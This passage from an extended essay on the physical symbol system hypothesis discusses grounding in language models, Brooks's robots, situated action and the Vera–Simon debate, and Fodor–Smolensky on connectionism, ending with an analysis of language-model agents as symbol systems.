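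The mathematics defines reliability well, but it cannot show that models lack access to the world, because the missing arrow that represents this lack is a premise. Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to images and robot sensors, which they say supply only further representations. A human brain also receives only nerve impulses from the eye, so they need another way to distinguish humans from models, and they offer experience. That turns a question about reference into one about consciousness. They also count the output of a model's tools as more content, although when a model runs a program and reads the result, no person wrote it.

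Cojocariu's better argument for borrowing concerns the raters. Natural selection shaped the frog's detector according to whether it helped frogs catch flies, whereas people select a model's answers by reading sentences. If the raters share a mistaken belief, training rewards the mistake. This is a serious problem for the claim that fine-tuning gives a model the function of tracking facts, at least where human opinion is the only source of reward. The problem is less serious where developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, because the raters' beliefs no longer matter, but passing tests does little to ground a word like "cat".

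Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model can have grounded states without understanding anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that it is unclear what such grounding achieves. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post adds that an industrial controller would also have grounded states, since engineers tune its internal states until it works. On their theory that may be true, and the controller would represent something very simple.

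In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language, the robot's posture and its movements together. Training keeps some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. If such a robot learns to fetch a cup, its success depends on whether the cup ends up in its gripper.

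## Brooks's robots and intelligence without central representation

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, who led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that built the robot Genghis, thought researchers should first build machines that could sense and move in ordinary rooms, and work on reasoning later. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he called the symbol system hypothesis "fundamentally flawed" and proposed a rival, the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must "have its representations grounded in the physical world." A robot therefore has to get all its knowledge through sensors, rather than from facts typed into it, and express all its goals through movement. A robot that learns to pick up a cup from whether the cup ends up in its gripper is close to what Brooks wanted.

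Harnad also wanted grounding, but as a foundation for symbols, whereas Brooks reported that once he had connected robots to the world in this way, the need for traditional symbolic representations faded entirely. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that needs to know where a chair is can look, provided it looks in the right way and often enough, but it can't do this if the chair is in another room.

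Brooks took the hypothesis to mean that perception supplies a central reasoner with a description of the world in terms of named objects and their relations. His example is an old planning puzzle in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas to reach them. The programmer describes the box, the bananas and what is above what. This description is useless to a monkey that wants to know whether the bananas are rotten, so Brooks concludes that a good description depends on the task. He is right about that, but the 1976 definition of a symbol system does not require perception to supply a general description, and Brooks himself calls this requirement an "implicit idea".

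### The argument from evolution

Brooks defended his order of work with the history of life, both here and in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). By his dates, single-celled life appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Farming began 19,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000. Brooks infers from this timing that reasoning and language are fairly simple for a creature that can already move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive.

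Brooks's inference from evolutionary time is shaky. Time measures difficulty only if natural selection favoured reasoning all along, and nothing suggests that it did. Also, nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first vertebrates, so most of that time went on the evolution of cells, not of seeing or walking. Brooks considers the opposite reading, that symbols were the breakthrough that made later progress so quick, and that researchers can therefore start with them. He answers that robots based on symbols performed worse than his own, so his argument from evolution depends on the robots' performance. He was right about what engineers would find hard, though, since a computer beat the world chess champion long before any robot could reliably clear a table.

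### Crossing a room with a model

When Brooks began, most artificial intelligence researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution, according to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls this framework "sense-model-plan-act". To cross a room, such a robot

1. takes pictures or measures distances,
2. builds a model of the room that includes the obstacles and its own position,
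3. finds a path through the model, and
4. moves along the path.

While a robot plans from an internal model of a room, it ignores the room itself. This is harmless if the room stays the same, but people keep moving. The Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels that Hans Moravec programmed in the 1970s, moved a metre, stopped, took pictures and computed for ten to fifteen minutes before it moved again. In ten minutes someone could walk across a five-metre room about 150 times. Moravec (1981) reports in *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* that the cart took about five hours to finish a 20-metre course.

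The Cart's model could also go wrong in an empty room. In one run that Moravec (1980) describes in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, the program kept underestimating how far the Cart had moved. It recorded the same obstacles twice in different places and eventually treated a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to empty the model, and the Cart then ran into a cardboard shape it had not detected.

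Shakey did better, but in rooms that its builders had prepared. They had painted each side of its blocks a different colour and fitted dark baseboards so that the camera could find the edge of the floor. A person sometimes secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Brooks observes that nobody ever adapted these early robots to places where things moved all the time.

### Avoid, wander, explore

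Brooks's alternative was the subsumption architecture, which he first used on a robot called Allen. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divides the controller by what the robot does instead of by stages of processing. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The layers consist of small finite-state machines, each of which is always in one of a limited number of states, connected by wires that carry short messages.

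Allen was about 43 centimetres wide and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its bottom layer avoided objects by treating each sonar echo as a push away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. The layer added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, moved the robot in the resulting direction. Suppose a person stands one metre in front of Allen and there is a wall two metres to its left. The person counts as a backward push of strength 1 and the wall as a rightward push of strength 1/4, so Allen backs away, slightly to the right. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly ahead.

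The second layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so, it picks a random heading and combines it with the pushes from the bottom layer. The third layer makes the robot explore by looking for a distant open space and heading for it. If that space lies straight ahead with a pull of 1, the pull cancels the person's push and leaves the wall's push of 1/4. If this is enough to set the robot moving, the robot steps to the right and can then get past the person.

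A higher layer takes control by suppression. Its wire joins one of the lower layer's wires, and any message it sends replaces the lower layer's messages for a short time. In later robots that time was two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the higher layer fails or runs late, the lower layer takes over again without anything having to detect the fault. Brooks could also finish and test the bottom layer before he built the next one, and never had to change it afterwards.

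Brooks tested Allen in a laboratory and a machine room. When people walked in front of the robot, it went around them and still reached its goal. It ran for several hours without hitting anything, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were "careful to move slowly." Sonar errors sometimes led it to select a goal behind a wall. It then stopped where the pull toward the goal and the push away from the wall cancelled out, until a module detected that it was idle and started a new search.

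On this task, Allen was clearly better than the Cart. But Allen only went to whichever open space its sonar found, while Shakey could accept a typed goal and push a particular block to a particular place. Brooks concedes that Allen and Shakey did different kinds of tasks, and adds that Shakey could not have done Allen's.

Brooks was also much less opposed to models in the 1986 paper than in later ones. The paper lists eight levels of competence, and those after exploring include building maps, noticing changes, reasoning about identifiable objects and making plans. Brooks had completed the first two levels and part of the third. So when he wrote in 1990 that the need for symbols fades, he had not yet built the levels where, judging by his list, symbols would be most useful.

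### What Herbert and Genghis could do

Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed, took the idea furthest. It wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans from people's desks. It remembered nothing for more than three seconds, and its behaviours did not send each other messages. A laser system found a can and turned the robot until the arm faced it. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. The hand closed however the can got there, so a person could also give Herbert one.

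The robot retraced its route without a map. Its rules for turning at doors depended on how far apart its fingers were, which showed whether it was holding a can, so it followed one set of rules on the way out and another on the way home. Anyone watching might have thought that it had planned the trip. Simon had made a related point in 1969 when he wrote that an ant's path across a beach is complicated mainly because the beach is.

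Herbert found cans in tens of trials and picked them up more than a hundred times, but it did the whole job, from leaving to returning with a can, only once. Its chips worked loose within about fifteen minutes, and because of this hardware fault, nobody knows how often the complete method would have worked.

Brooks's robot Genghis weighed a kilogram and walked over rough ground on six legs. One layer of its control system made it stand, and the next made it walk without sensing anything. Further layers used force sensors to adjust to the ground, whiskers to lift its feet over obstacles, and infrared sensors to follow a warm body. It had no central record of where its body or legs were. It could follow a person across a room, but it could not tell one person from another or go somewhere and wait for them.

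Brooks acknowledged that he did not know how to combine more than about a dozen behaviours, and that his group had not managed to get a robot to learn a new one.

### What Brooks rejects

Brooks objects to representing the world as discrete objects, but he accepts discrete machinery. One of his programs followed a black bin on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor and a pink plastic flamingo without any internal notion of an object. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry ran on controllers in which every message was a single bit.

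Brooks also denies that a message stands for a fixed thing, since its meaning depends on the parts that send and receive it. But apart from the random headings, each machine's state and inputs determine what it does next. Messages often get lost and the clocks are not synchronized, which makes the robots harder to predict, but Brooks accepts this to keep the parts simple, not as a matter of principle.

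Brooks's controllers are more static than Newell and Simon's symbol systems. The wiring is fixed, and a running program can create new structures only from spare parts already in place. One six-legged robot learned to walk, after about twenty trials per leg, by discovering when to switch on each of the behaviours its programmers had written.

Brooks consistently opposes a central model of the world that everything else consults, but he allows partial representations. Maja Matarić's robot Toto made a map as it followed walls, by assigning a spare piece of its network to each landmark and linking it to the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. When somebody pressed a button for a destination, activation spread from that landmark's piece through the links, and the piece for the robot's current location received a signal indicating which way to go. Brooks says that Toto could plan and have expectations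 without symbols. By Newell and Simon's test, each piece designated a landmark, because the robot used it to get there. However, Toto could not copy these pieces or combine them into new expressions, so it was not a physical symbol system.

A generally intelligent robot of this kind would refute the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, but none of these robots came near general intelligence. Allen is not evidence against the claim that symbol systems are sufficient, either. Its network ran as a simulation on a separate computer built for LISP, so a physical symbol system steered it around people. On Touretzky's stricter definition, though, the messages that steered it were signals, not symbols.

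### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount of skilled activity needs no reasoning. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), he gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle. A player who knows which corners and edges to look for can place each piece by eye, and a correct move never spoils a later one. For him, the limit comes when the present scene doesn't contain enough information to settle what to do. He lists five kinds of activity that go beyond it:

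- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour has to be predicted
- preparing for things that are out of sight or in the future
- following advice or a recipe written from nobody's particular viewpoint
- solving problems, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator
- creative activity, including much of language

Making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may need only reflexes, but the person making the tea has to work out how many cups to put on the tray for guests in the other room.

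Kirsh's second argument is about learning. Suppose a robot's hand closes when the robot stops and sees a streak of red, because that works for Coke cans. This rule doesn't help it grasp a coffee cup. A robot with a more abstract description of both objects could recognize that they are alike in the way that matters for grasping. Kirsh also doubts that concepts are too slow to guide action, since speakers choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds. He concludes that any plausible household robot will need symbolic representations "at least sometimes".

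In "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Brooks argues that his robots should be allowed to improve gradually, since nobody dismisses an elephant because it cannot play chess or complains that a medical program cannot climb mountains. This is a fair defence of his research, but he claimed more. In 1991 he denied that he had exaggerated to win converts, and wrote that his approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence. Kirsh's examples are a strong objection to that claim. They give less support to Newell and Simon's hypothesis, because Kirsh allows that a system might have concepts without any separate internal symbols.

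Taniguchi and colleagues share Brooks's dislike of the symbol system hypothesis, but point out that subsumption is a way for a person to design a robot's behaviour. They think it would be hard to get from subsumption to a machine that gradually acquires language. Brooks's failure to produce new behaviours through learning supports this view.

Another critique, *Intelligence without Robots*, questions whether agents need physical bodies and proposes that researchers study them in real software, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments cost little. A program there has to cope with a changing environment that it did not create, which is much of what Brooks wanted a robot to do.

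### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Brooks had predicted that putting symbolic planning on top of fast reactions would only postpone the planner's failure, but most roboticists built such robots anyway. A common design had a bottom layer of rapid feedback loops, a middle layer that chose which routine to run, and a top layer that planned without delaying the other two. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, the best-known product of Brooks's own company, iRobot, also came to use an internal representation. Early models bounced around a room by simple rules, but from 2015 the more expensive ones built a map so that they could clean in straight rows and return to where they had stopped.

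The newest robots keep the division by speed but learn most of their skills from data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, uses two models. One reasons about a request and the scene, then writes out the steps in ordinary language. The other takes the steps one at a time and uses camera images to turn each into movements. Figure's humanoid robots use a similar system called Helix. In the 2025 version, a large network interpreted images and instructions seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one controlled the arms, hands and head 200 times a second. In January 2026, Figure added a third network that keeps the robot balanced.

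Brooks was right about the lower levels. The fast networks go from images to movement without first listing the objects in the room, and they correct themselves by looking again. He was wrong that the need for symbols would fade, at least if a plan written in words counts as symbolic. These robots also depart from his decentralised design. In Helix, the large network sends the small one a list of numbers that summarises the scene and the instruction. This list is a shared internal representation, even though nobody can read it as a set of facts. Waymo's self-driving taxis depart further, because they carry detailed maps and predict where each pedestrian will go. Their task resembles crossing a room, but they refresh their model many times a second, whereas sense-model-plan-act failed on the Cart partly because each cycle took ten minutes.

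On the blog where he published *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn to be dexterous, however much money their makers spend. His main reason is that the makers rely on video, which does not record touch.

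## Situated action and the reply of Vera and Simon

Brooks based his case on robots. In the early 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman came to a related conclusion by watching people use a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Cognitive scientists commonly explained people's actions as carrying out plans held in their heads. Suchman argued that people respond to their circumstances as they meet them, and that a plan is only one of the things they draw on. This view is called situated action. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book based on her dissertation a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of cognitive science.

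*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and steers to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan first and then responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, has a destination but no charted course. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Scientists usually take the European as their model of purposeful action. Suchman thinks this is a mistake, because "the essential nature of situated action, however planned or unplanned, is Trukese."

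### The photocopier that assumed a plan

The copier was large and fairly complicated, so its designers attached an "expert help system", a program that displayed instructions on a screen. They wanted it to give each instruction at the right moment, as a human teacher would. It worked like this:

1. The program asked the user about her originals and the copies she wanted.
2. Her answers determined a job, and the job determined a plan, which was a fixed sequence of steps.
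3. The program displayed instructions for the first few steps.
4. When it detected the last action that the display called for, it moved on to the next display.

The program treated whatever the user did as a step in carrying out its plan. But it could detect only actions such as a choice on the screen or the closing of a cover, not how she had understood an instruction or whether she had found the right part of the machine.

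Suppose a photocopier's display tells a user to put a page face down on the glass and close the cover, but she puts it face up. The program detects the closed cover, infers that the page is in place and shows the next display. She takes the new display as a sign that she placed the page correctly, so she has no reason to check it. She discovers the mistake only when the copies come out blank.

Suchman videotaped first-time users of the system and compared their interactions with ordinary conversation, where people constantly notice and repair misunderstandings. In one exchange she quotes, a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that their feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The doctor realises that the patient doesn't know the word and explains it. The copier had no comparable way to detect that an apparently correct response came from a misunderstanding.

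Suchman concludes that a plan is more like a map than a model of action. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also see the ground. Similarly, "close the cover" is a useful instruction only because the user can look for the cover. People use plans to think ahead and, afterwards, to explain what they did, but in her view plans do not determine their actions.

The study is good evidence that a program with a correct plan but almost no access to the user's actions cannot detect when she has made a mistake. It is weaker evidence about the user's own mind, because the copier would have failed just as badly with a user who was following a mistaken plan as with one who was improvising. In a later remark in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman says that people definitely make plans and refer to them, and blames the system's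 failure on its limited access to what people were doing.

### Pengi and the bee that is chasing me

Agre and Chapman (1987) also accept in *Pengi* that people often make and follow plans, but they think improvisation is more basic. Someone following a plan still has to decide from moment to moment what to do. To show how far improvisation could go, they wrote Pengi, a program that plays the arcade game Pengo. The player moves a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Spector explains in *Situated Activity* that both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. A bee that gets close enough kills the penguin, and the penguin can kill bees with the blocks it kicks.

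A conventional program would keep a model of the maze with a name and a position for each bee, such as BEE-1 and BEE-2. Pengi has no such names and instead represents things as "the bee that is chasing me", "the block I'm pushing" and "the corridor I am running along", identifying them by their relation to the penguin and their importance for what the penguin is doing.

If BEE-1 stops chasing the penguin and BEE-2 starts, the conventional program has to update its records of both bees and work out which one the penguin should now run from. In Pengi, "the bee that is chasing me" now refers to the second bee, and the same rule, "when you are being chased, run away", still applies. However, Pengi cannot keep track of which bee is which. That hardly matters in Pengo, where one bee is as dangerous as another, but it would matter for a robot that had to return a mug to the person who lent it.

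Chapman, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, concludes that plans are not necessary for activity and not necessarily useful in it. Agre, more cautiously, thinks that the order in an organism's behaviour emerges from its continual interaction with its surroundings rather than from executing a plan, although people regularly make and use plans in the everyday sense.

### The ant on the beach

Simon had made part of this argument in 1969 with his ant, whose path across a beach is complicated mainly because the beach is. The ant only deals with obstacles as it meets them. Simon suggested that the same might be true of people, and that "the intellective component of man" might be fairly simple. He had therefore located much of behaviour's complexity in the environment six years before he and Newell presented the physical symbol system hypothesis in their Turing lecture. Agre and Chapman used the ant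 to explain why a Pengo player seems so purposeful.

In their 1993 article, Vera and Simon agree that an ant needs no map of the beach, but point out that some animals need more. If someone carries a chimpanzee by a roundabout route to hidden food in an area it knows, it will later return to the food by the most direct path. It can't do this by reacting to obstacles, because nothing in front of it indicates where the food is.

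### Vera and Simon's argument

Vera and Simon's main aim was to show that situated action and symbol processing are not rivals. Their argument has five steps:

1. A symbol, in their broad sense, is any pattern that designates something.
2. Any system that acts to suit its situation needs at least one internal link between situation and action, such as "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left".
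3. One side of this link designates the bend and the other designates the turn, so both are symbols.
4. Brooks's robots and Pengi work through such links, so they are symbol systems.
5. Older symbolic programs had already responded quickly to changing surroundings, so situated action is no reason to give up symbols.

Advocates of situated action had often appealed to experience. An experienced driver follows the road without thinking about the steering wheel, and a blind person feels the kerb rather than the cane. Vera and Simon answer, as they do about recognising people, that a symbol need not be conscious. They add that drivers can steer without thinking only because they have learned a great deal about driving.

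Vera and Simon also have a good reply to the claim that Pengi's representations are not symbols because they are not tied to particular objects. "She" and "that block" refer to different things on different occasions, and it would be strange to deny that they are symbols. This reply also counts against the charge that the hypothesis assumes a fixed tie between symbol and thing, since Simon, who proposed the hypothesis with Newell, explicitly rejects such a tie.

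The weakest step in Vera and Simon's argument is from symbols to symbol systems, as it was for the neural network that steered Navlab. Michael Dawson's textbook chapter *Symbols and Situations*, on LibreTexts, reports Andrew Wells's 1996 objection that Newell and Simon's definition requires a universal machine, and that Brooks's robots are not universal and so cannot be physical symbol systems. The same objection applies to Pengi, which depends on rules that its programmers had to supply in advance for every state of the game.

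### Symbolic programs that look before they act

The claim about older programs is easier to test, and Vera and Simon support it with several examples. The simplest is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

One program solves the puzzle from memory. It keeps a list of goals and never looks at the pegs, so it cannot recover if somebody moves a disk. Another program keeps no list. Before every move, it looks for the largest disk that has not reached its destination. If other disks block this one, it looks for the largest of them and tries to move it to the third peg, repeating the process if that disk is blocked too.

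When three disks start on peg A and must be moved to peg C, the program finds that the medium disk is blocking the large one and that the small disk is blocking the medium one, so it moves the small disk to C. Then it looks again, finds the medium disk free and moves it to B. It solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible. If somebody moves a disk or interrupts the program, it looks at the pegs and continues.

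Vera and Simon say that this program meets every criterion for situated action although it clearly processes symbols. It represents "the largest disk not yet on the goal peg", which refers to different disks at different times, as Pengi's bee does. They also report that people new to the puzzle often use a strategy like this one, and tend to plan more as they get better, working out whole groups of moves.

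Jill Larkin's program DiBS uses a similar method to solve equations and to model how people make coffee. Larkin observed 100 errors in coffee making. In 70 of them, the equipment hid something the person needed to know, such as whether the pot was already full. This is good evidence for the situated view that people depend on what they can see instead of keeping track in their heads, and it comes from a researcher who worked with symbolic programs.

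Phoenix, developed by Paul Cohen and colleagues, simulates fighting forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers have reflexes that move them away from flames within seconds, while planning and carrying out a plan can take hours. If the plan sends two bulldozers to meet at the same place and a change of wind forces one to retreat, the planner detects this at its next routine check and revises the plan. Cohen and colleagues added a planner because they did not believe that reflexes alone could arrange such a meeting.

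Phoenix shows that plans and quick reactions can coexist in one program, but the fires it fights are simulated. Navlab, a robot vehicle, is stronger evidence because it drove itself half a mile through a real suburb with three intersections. Its developers had earlier built indoor robots similar to Brooks's, but these failed badly outdoors.

### Plans in a canoe and fractions in a kitchen

*Cognitive Science* published the article and several replies in the same 1993 issue. The replies included Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, Greeno and Moore's *Situativity and Symbols*, and others by Agre and by William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems.

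Vera and Simon's dispute with Suchman centred on her example of a canoeist running rapids. In her book, Suchman says that canoeists may plan a route but will abandon the plan and rely on skill once they have to deal with the details of the current. Vera and Simon reply that this could get a canoeist killed. They say an expert's plan consists of a rough path and strategies for returning to it, for example after dodging a rock.

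Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation*, thinks Vera and Simon misread Suchman, who was explaining how people use plans and did not think plans irrelevant. In Suchman's example of a canoeist who plans a route through rapids, both sides agree that the plan is a sketch and that the canoeist fills in the details by looking. They disagree about whether the plan still affects the canoeist's path once the canoe is in the rapids. Researchers could test this by giving equally skilled canoeists different routes and checking whether their paths still differ after the first few rocks.

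James Greeno, an educational psychologist, discussed a person who needed three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Instead of multiplying the fractions, the person measured half a cup, spread it out in a circle and cut away a quarter. Greeno and the anthropologist Jean Lave argued that knowledge from school often does not help people with practical problems, and Greeno recommended teaching with physical models. Vera and Simon accept that this is a serious problem for schools. But they deny that it is evidence against symbolic accounts of thinking, because the person may have used symbolic knowledge about circles and cups instead of fractions. Clancey sees the story as an example of inventiveness, since the person found a new way to see the problem while handling the cheese.

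### What is about words and what is about facts

Agre complained that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right." Clancey similarly argues that if Brooks's robots are symbol systems, the term covers vending machines, cats and people alike, and no longer helps anyone build a better robot. This criticism is fair to how Vera and Simon use the term, but less fair to their definition, which requires a memory whose structures the system can store and modify. They call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" without checking them against that requirement.

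The dispute over Pengi is about words, because it would continue even if everyone agreed about how the program worked. Agre and Chapman could show Vera and Simon every connection in the program, and the two sides would still disagree about whether "the bee that is chasing me" is a symbol. No experiment could settle that, although people can still argue that one definition is more useful than another.

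Clancey's main objection is that Vera and Simon use "symbol" both for things that someone reads and interprets, such as a map or a recipe, and for structures inside a body that a scientist interprets. DNA, for example, represents something to a biologist but not to the organism that carries it. By using one word for both, he thinks, Vera and Simon assume without evidence that the brain works with something like written notes. The distinction weakens their inference from how people use written symbols to how brains work, but it doesn't show that their conclusion is false.

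Vera and Simon compare memory to an encyclopedia with an index, in which a stimulus leads to stored information. Clancey argues that each time a person acts, groups of neurons that took part in earlier actions combine in a new way, so perceiving, moving and learning happen together. On this view, the brain does not store descriptions and look them up. He takes the idea from the biologist Gerald Edelman and presents it as a simplified set of hypotheses. Evidence about the brain could decide between the two accounts, but in 1993 Clancey's was less well developed than the programs it was supposed to replace.

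Clancey also argues that symbolic programs can't go beyond the concepts that people give them. His example is AARON, a program that could produce endless different drawings, all with a few people and many trees but none with a crocodile. Its creator had to rewrite it four times in ten years. The criticism is fair to AARON but weaker against the hypothesis, which requires only that some symbol system could do better.

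### Words as part of the situation

Agre continued to work on the situated approach. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, he and Ian Horswill argued that researchers should study the habits and conventions by which people keep their surroundings easy to act in. People arrange much of their environment, unlike Simon's ant, which did not arrange its beach. A cook who always returns the knives to the same drawer, for example, never has to plan a search for them.

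In *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025) treat words much as Suchman treats plans, as resources that people use and adjust as they go along. They build on work by Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi, who describes words as constraints on what people do together, not as codes for things. A word changes slowly compared with a conversation, so it can guide what the speakers do next, but each use can also change it a little.

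Suppose two people assembling a wardrobe start calling one kind of screw "the fat ones" so that each knows which screw to pass. When those screws run out, they may use the phrase for the next fattest kind, and when the wardrobe is finished they may never use it again. Gregoromichelaki and Mills hold that people constantly revise words in this way, sometimes within a single conversation, and that spoken words are less stable than written ones.

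This is a strong objection to static structure as an account of shared language, but a weaker one to Newell and Simon, whose machines can change what a symbol designates. Gregoromichelaki and Mills also want to abandon the idea that minds work by manipulating internal symbols. Their case rests largely on the philosophical view that processes are more basic than things. But a digital computer is also a physical process, and it still stores and manipulates symbols.

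They also take the fluency of language models as confirmation that human-made surroundings, including texts, contain a great deal of structure that a learner can use. This is close to Simon's point about the ant, except that the ant can leave the structure on the beach, while a language model has to store much of it in its connections.

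## What neural networks and language models show about the hypothesis

The connections in a language model are numbers, often many billions of them, which are set by training without anybody writing in rules or symbols. If such a network were generally intelligent and contained no symbol system, the claim that intelligence requires one would be false. In the 1980s, when networks could do very little, philosophers and psychologists were already arguing about whether networks could do without symbols.

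### John and the girl

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind by neural networks, fails unless the networks implement a symbol system. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. Someone who only memorises a phrase book lacks it, because he can learn "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Speakers have it because they know the parts of sentences and how to join them. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought, including that of animals. They bet that most animals that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

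A network with a separate unit for each thought could represent "John loves the girl" without being able to represent "the girl loves John", so it does not explain systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that somebody could build a symbol system out of a network, as engineers build one out of transistors. But then the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware.

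*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes networks as continuous dynamical systems whose numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that they had overlooked distributed representations, in which a thought is a pattern over many units, and that such patterns can have parts. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he explains how a network can bind a list of numbers that stands for a person to another that stands for a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other.

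Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Binding John to "lover" gives (1, 1, 2, 2), and binding the girl to "loved one" gives (3, −3, 1, −1). Adding these position by position gives (4, −2, 3, 1), which represents the thought that John loves the girl. The same procedure gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for the thought that the girl loves John. Multiplying each pair of numbers in the first thought by the lover role, (1, 1), and halving the sums recovers the lover: (4 − 2)/2 is 1 and (3 + 1)/2 is 2, giving (1, 2), which is John.

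Both thoughts use the same four units, and no unit stands for John. Smolensky's method therefore shows that a network can have structure without keeping its symbols in separate places. It does not show that networks will be systematic, since somebody has to choose the lists and the multiplication. Fodor's side held that a network that really used such parts would at best implement a symbol system. Smolensky wanted a new theory of computation in which many bindings could influence each other at once. No network was good at reasoning then, so neither side could settle the matter by inspecting one.

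### From tokens to vectors and back

Language models now offer something to inspect. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how they work, and the process has five steps:

1. The program splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. "Unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness", or 359, 71 and 66291.
2. It replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training.
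3. Layer after layer of the network adjusts each vector in the light of the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.
4. The last layer gives every piece in the vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
5. The program picks one piece, adds it to the text and starts again.

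Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the text so far is "The trophy is on the" and the scores are 3 for "shelf", 2 for "table" and 0 for "moon", the probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent.

Engineers use "tokens" for the pieces of text that a language model processes. In Newell and Simon's terms, each entry in the model's vocabulary is a symbol, and only its occurrences in a text are tokens. The assumptions of discreteness, determinism and static structure hold at some stages of the model's processing and fail at others.

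| Stage | Discrete? | Does the present state fix the next? | Static? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, the vocabulary is fixed |
| Vectors in the layers | No, except for rounding | Yes | The connections are, but a word's vector depends on its context |
| Probabilities | A continuous value for each item on a finite list | Yes | No, they change with every added token |
| Choice of a token | Yes | Not if the program picks at random | The chosen token stays in the text |

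A language model uses chance only at the last stage, when it picks the next token, and a program that always picks the most probable token uses none. The critics also use "determinism" in a wider sense, to mean a fixed link between a word and the thing it refers to. The model's interior is not deterministic in that sense, because its vector for "bat" depends on the surrounding words. A chip stores the network's vectors as binary digits, but a slightly different number in a vector means nearly the same thing. By David Lewis's reasoning about resistors, that makes the vectors analogue, even though they change in tiny steps.

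Ordinary use does not change a language model's connections. But if a family tells the model that "the cup" means the family's quiz trophy, it will use the phrase that way for as long as the remark remains in its input. After that, it will do so only if somebody has stored the remark and supplies it again.

### The five requirements, with and without a computer

By itself, a language model meets some of the 1976 requirements for a symbol system. It handles free designation well enough, since a user can write "let K stand for the recipe below" and ask it to double K. What it has written is stable as long as it fits into the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take in at once. The model can write any string of tokens but cannot erase one, so to modify an expression it has to write a corrected copy further down.

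The model fails the other two requirements. Its context window is finite, so the number of expressions is not even roughly unbounded. It also doesn't have an expression for each of its own processes. It can write "now check the sum" and then do so, which comes close to interpretation. But its behaviour comes from multiplications by connection strengths, and it cannot write a sentence that carries out or changes one chosen multiplication.

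Developers also let models work as agents that write files and run programs. Such an agent can save a procedure for adding numbers, run it, find a mistake, edit the file and run it again, which a pocket calculator cannot do. Its files last until they are changed or deleted, and engineers can add more storage. Every process the computer offers has a command that designates it, including starting another copy of the model. The agent therefore meets all five requirements about as well as any real machine can.

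An agent made of a language model and a computer satisfies Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system, which is unsurprising because the computer already satisfied it. Newell and Simon remark that their definition resembles "all general purpose computers". It would be more useful to know how much of the agent's intelligence depends on the files and programs, which developers could measure by taking them away.

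Language models run on digital computers, which makes the sufficiency claim easy to defend if "symbol" is used in its broad sense. Under Touretzky's stricter definition, the sufficiency claim depends on what the network does with its vectors, and so does the necessity claim.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in networks

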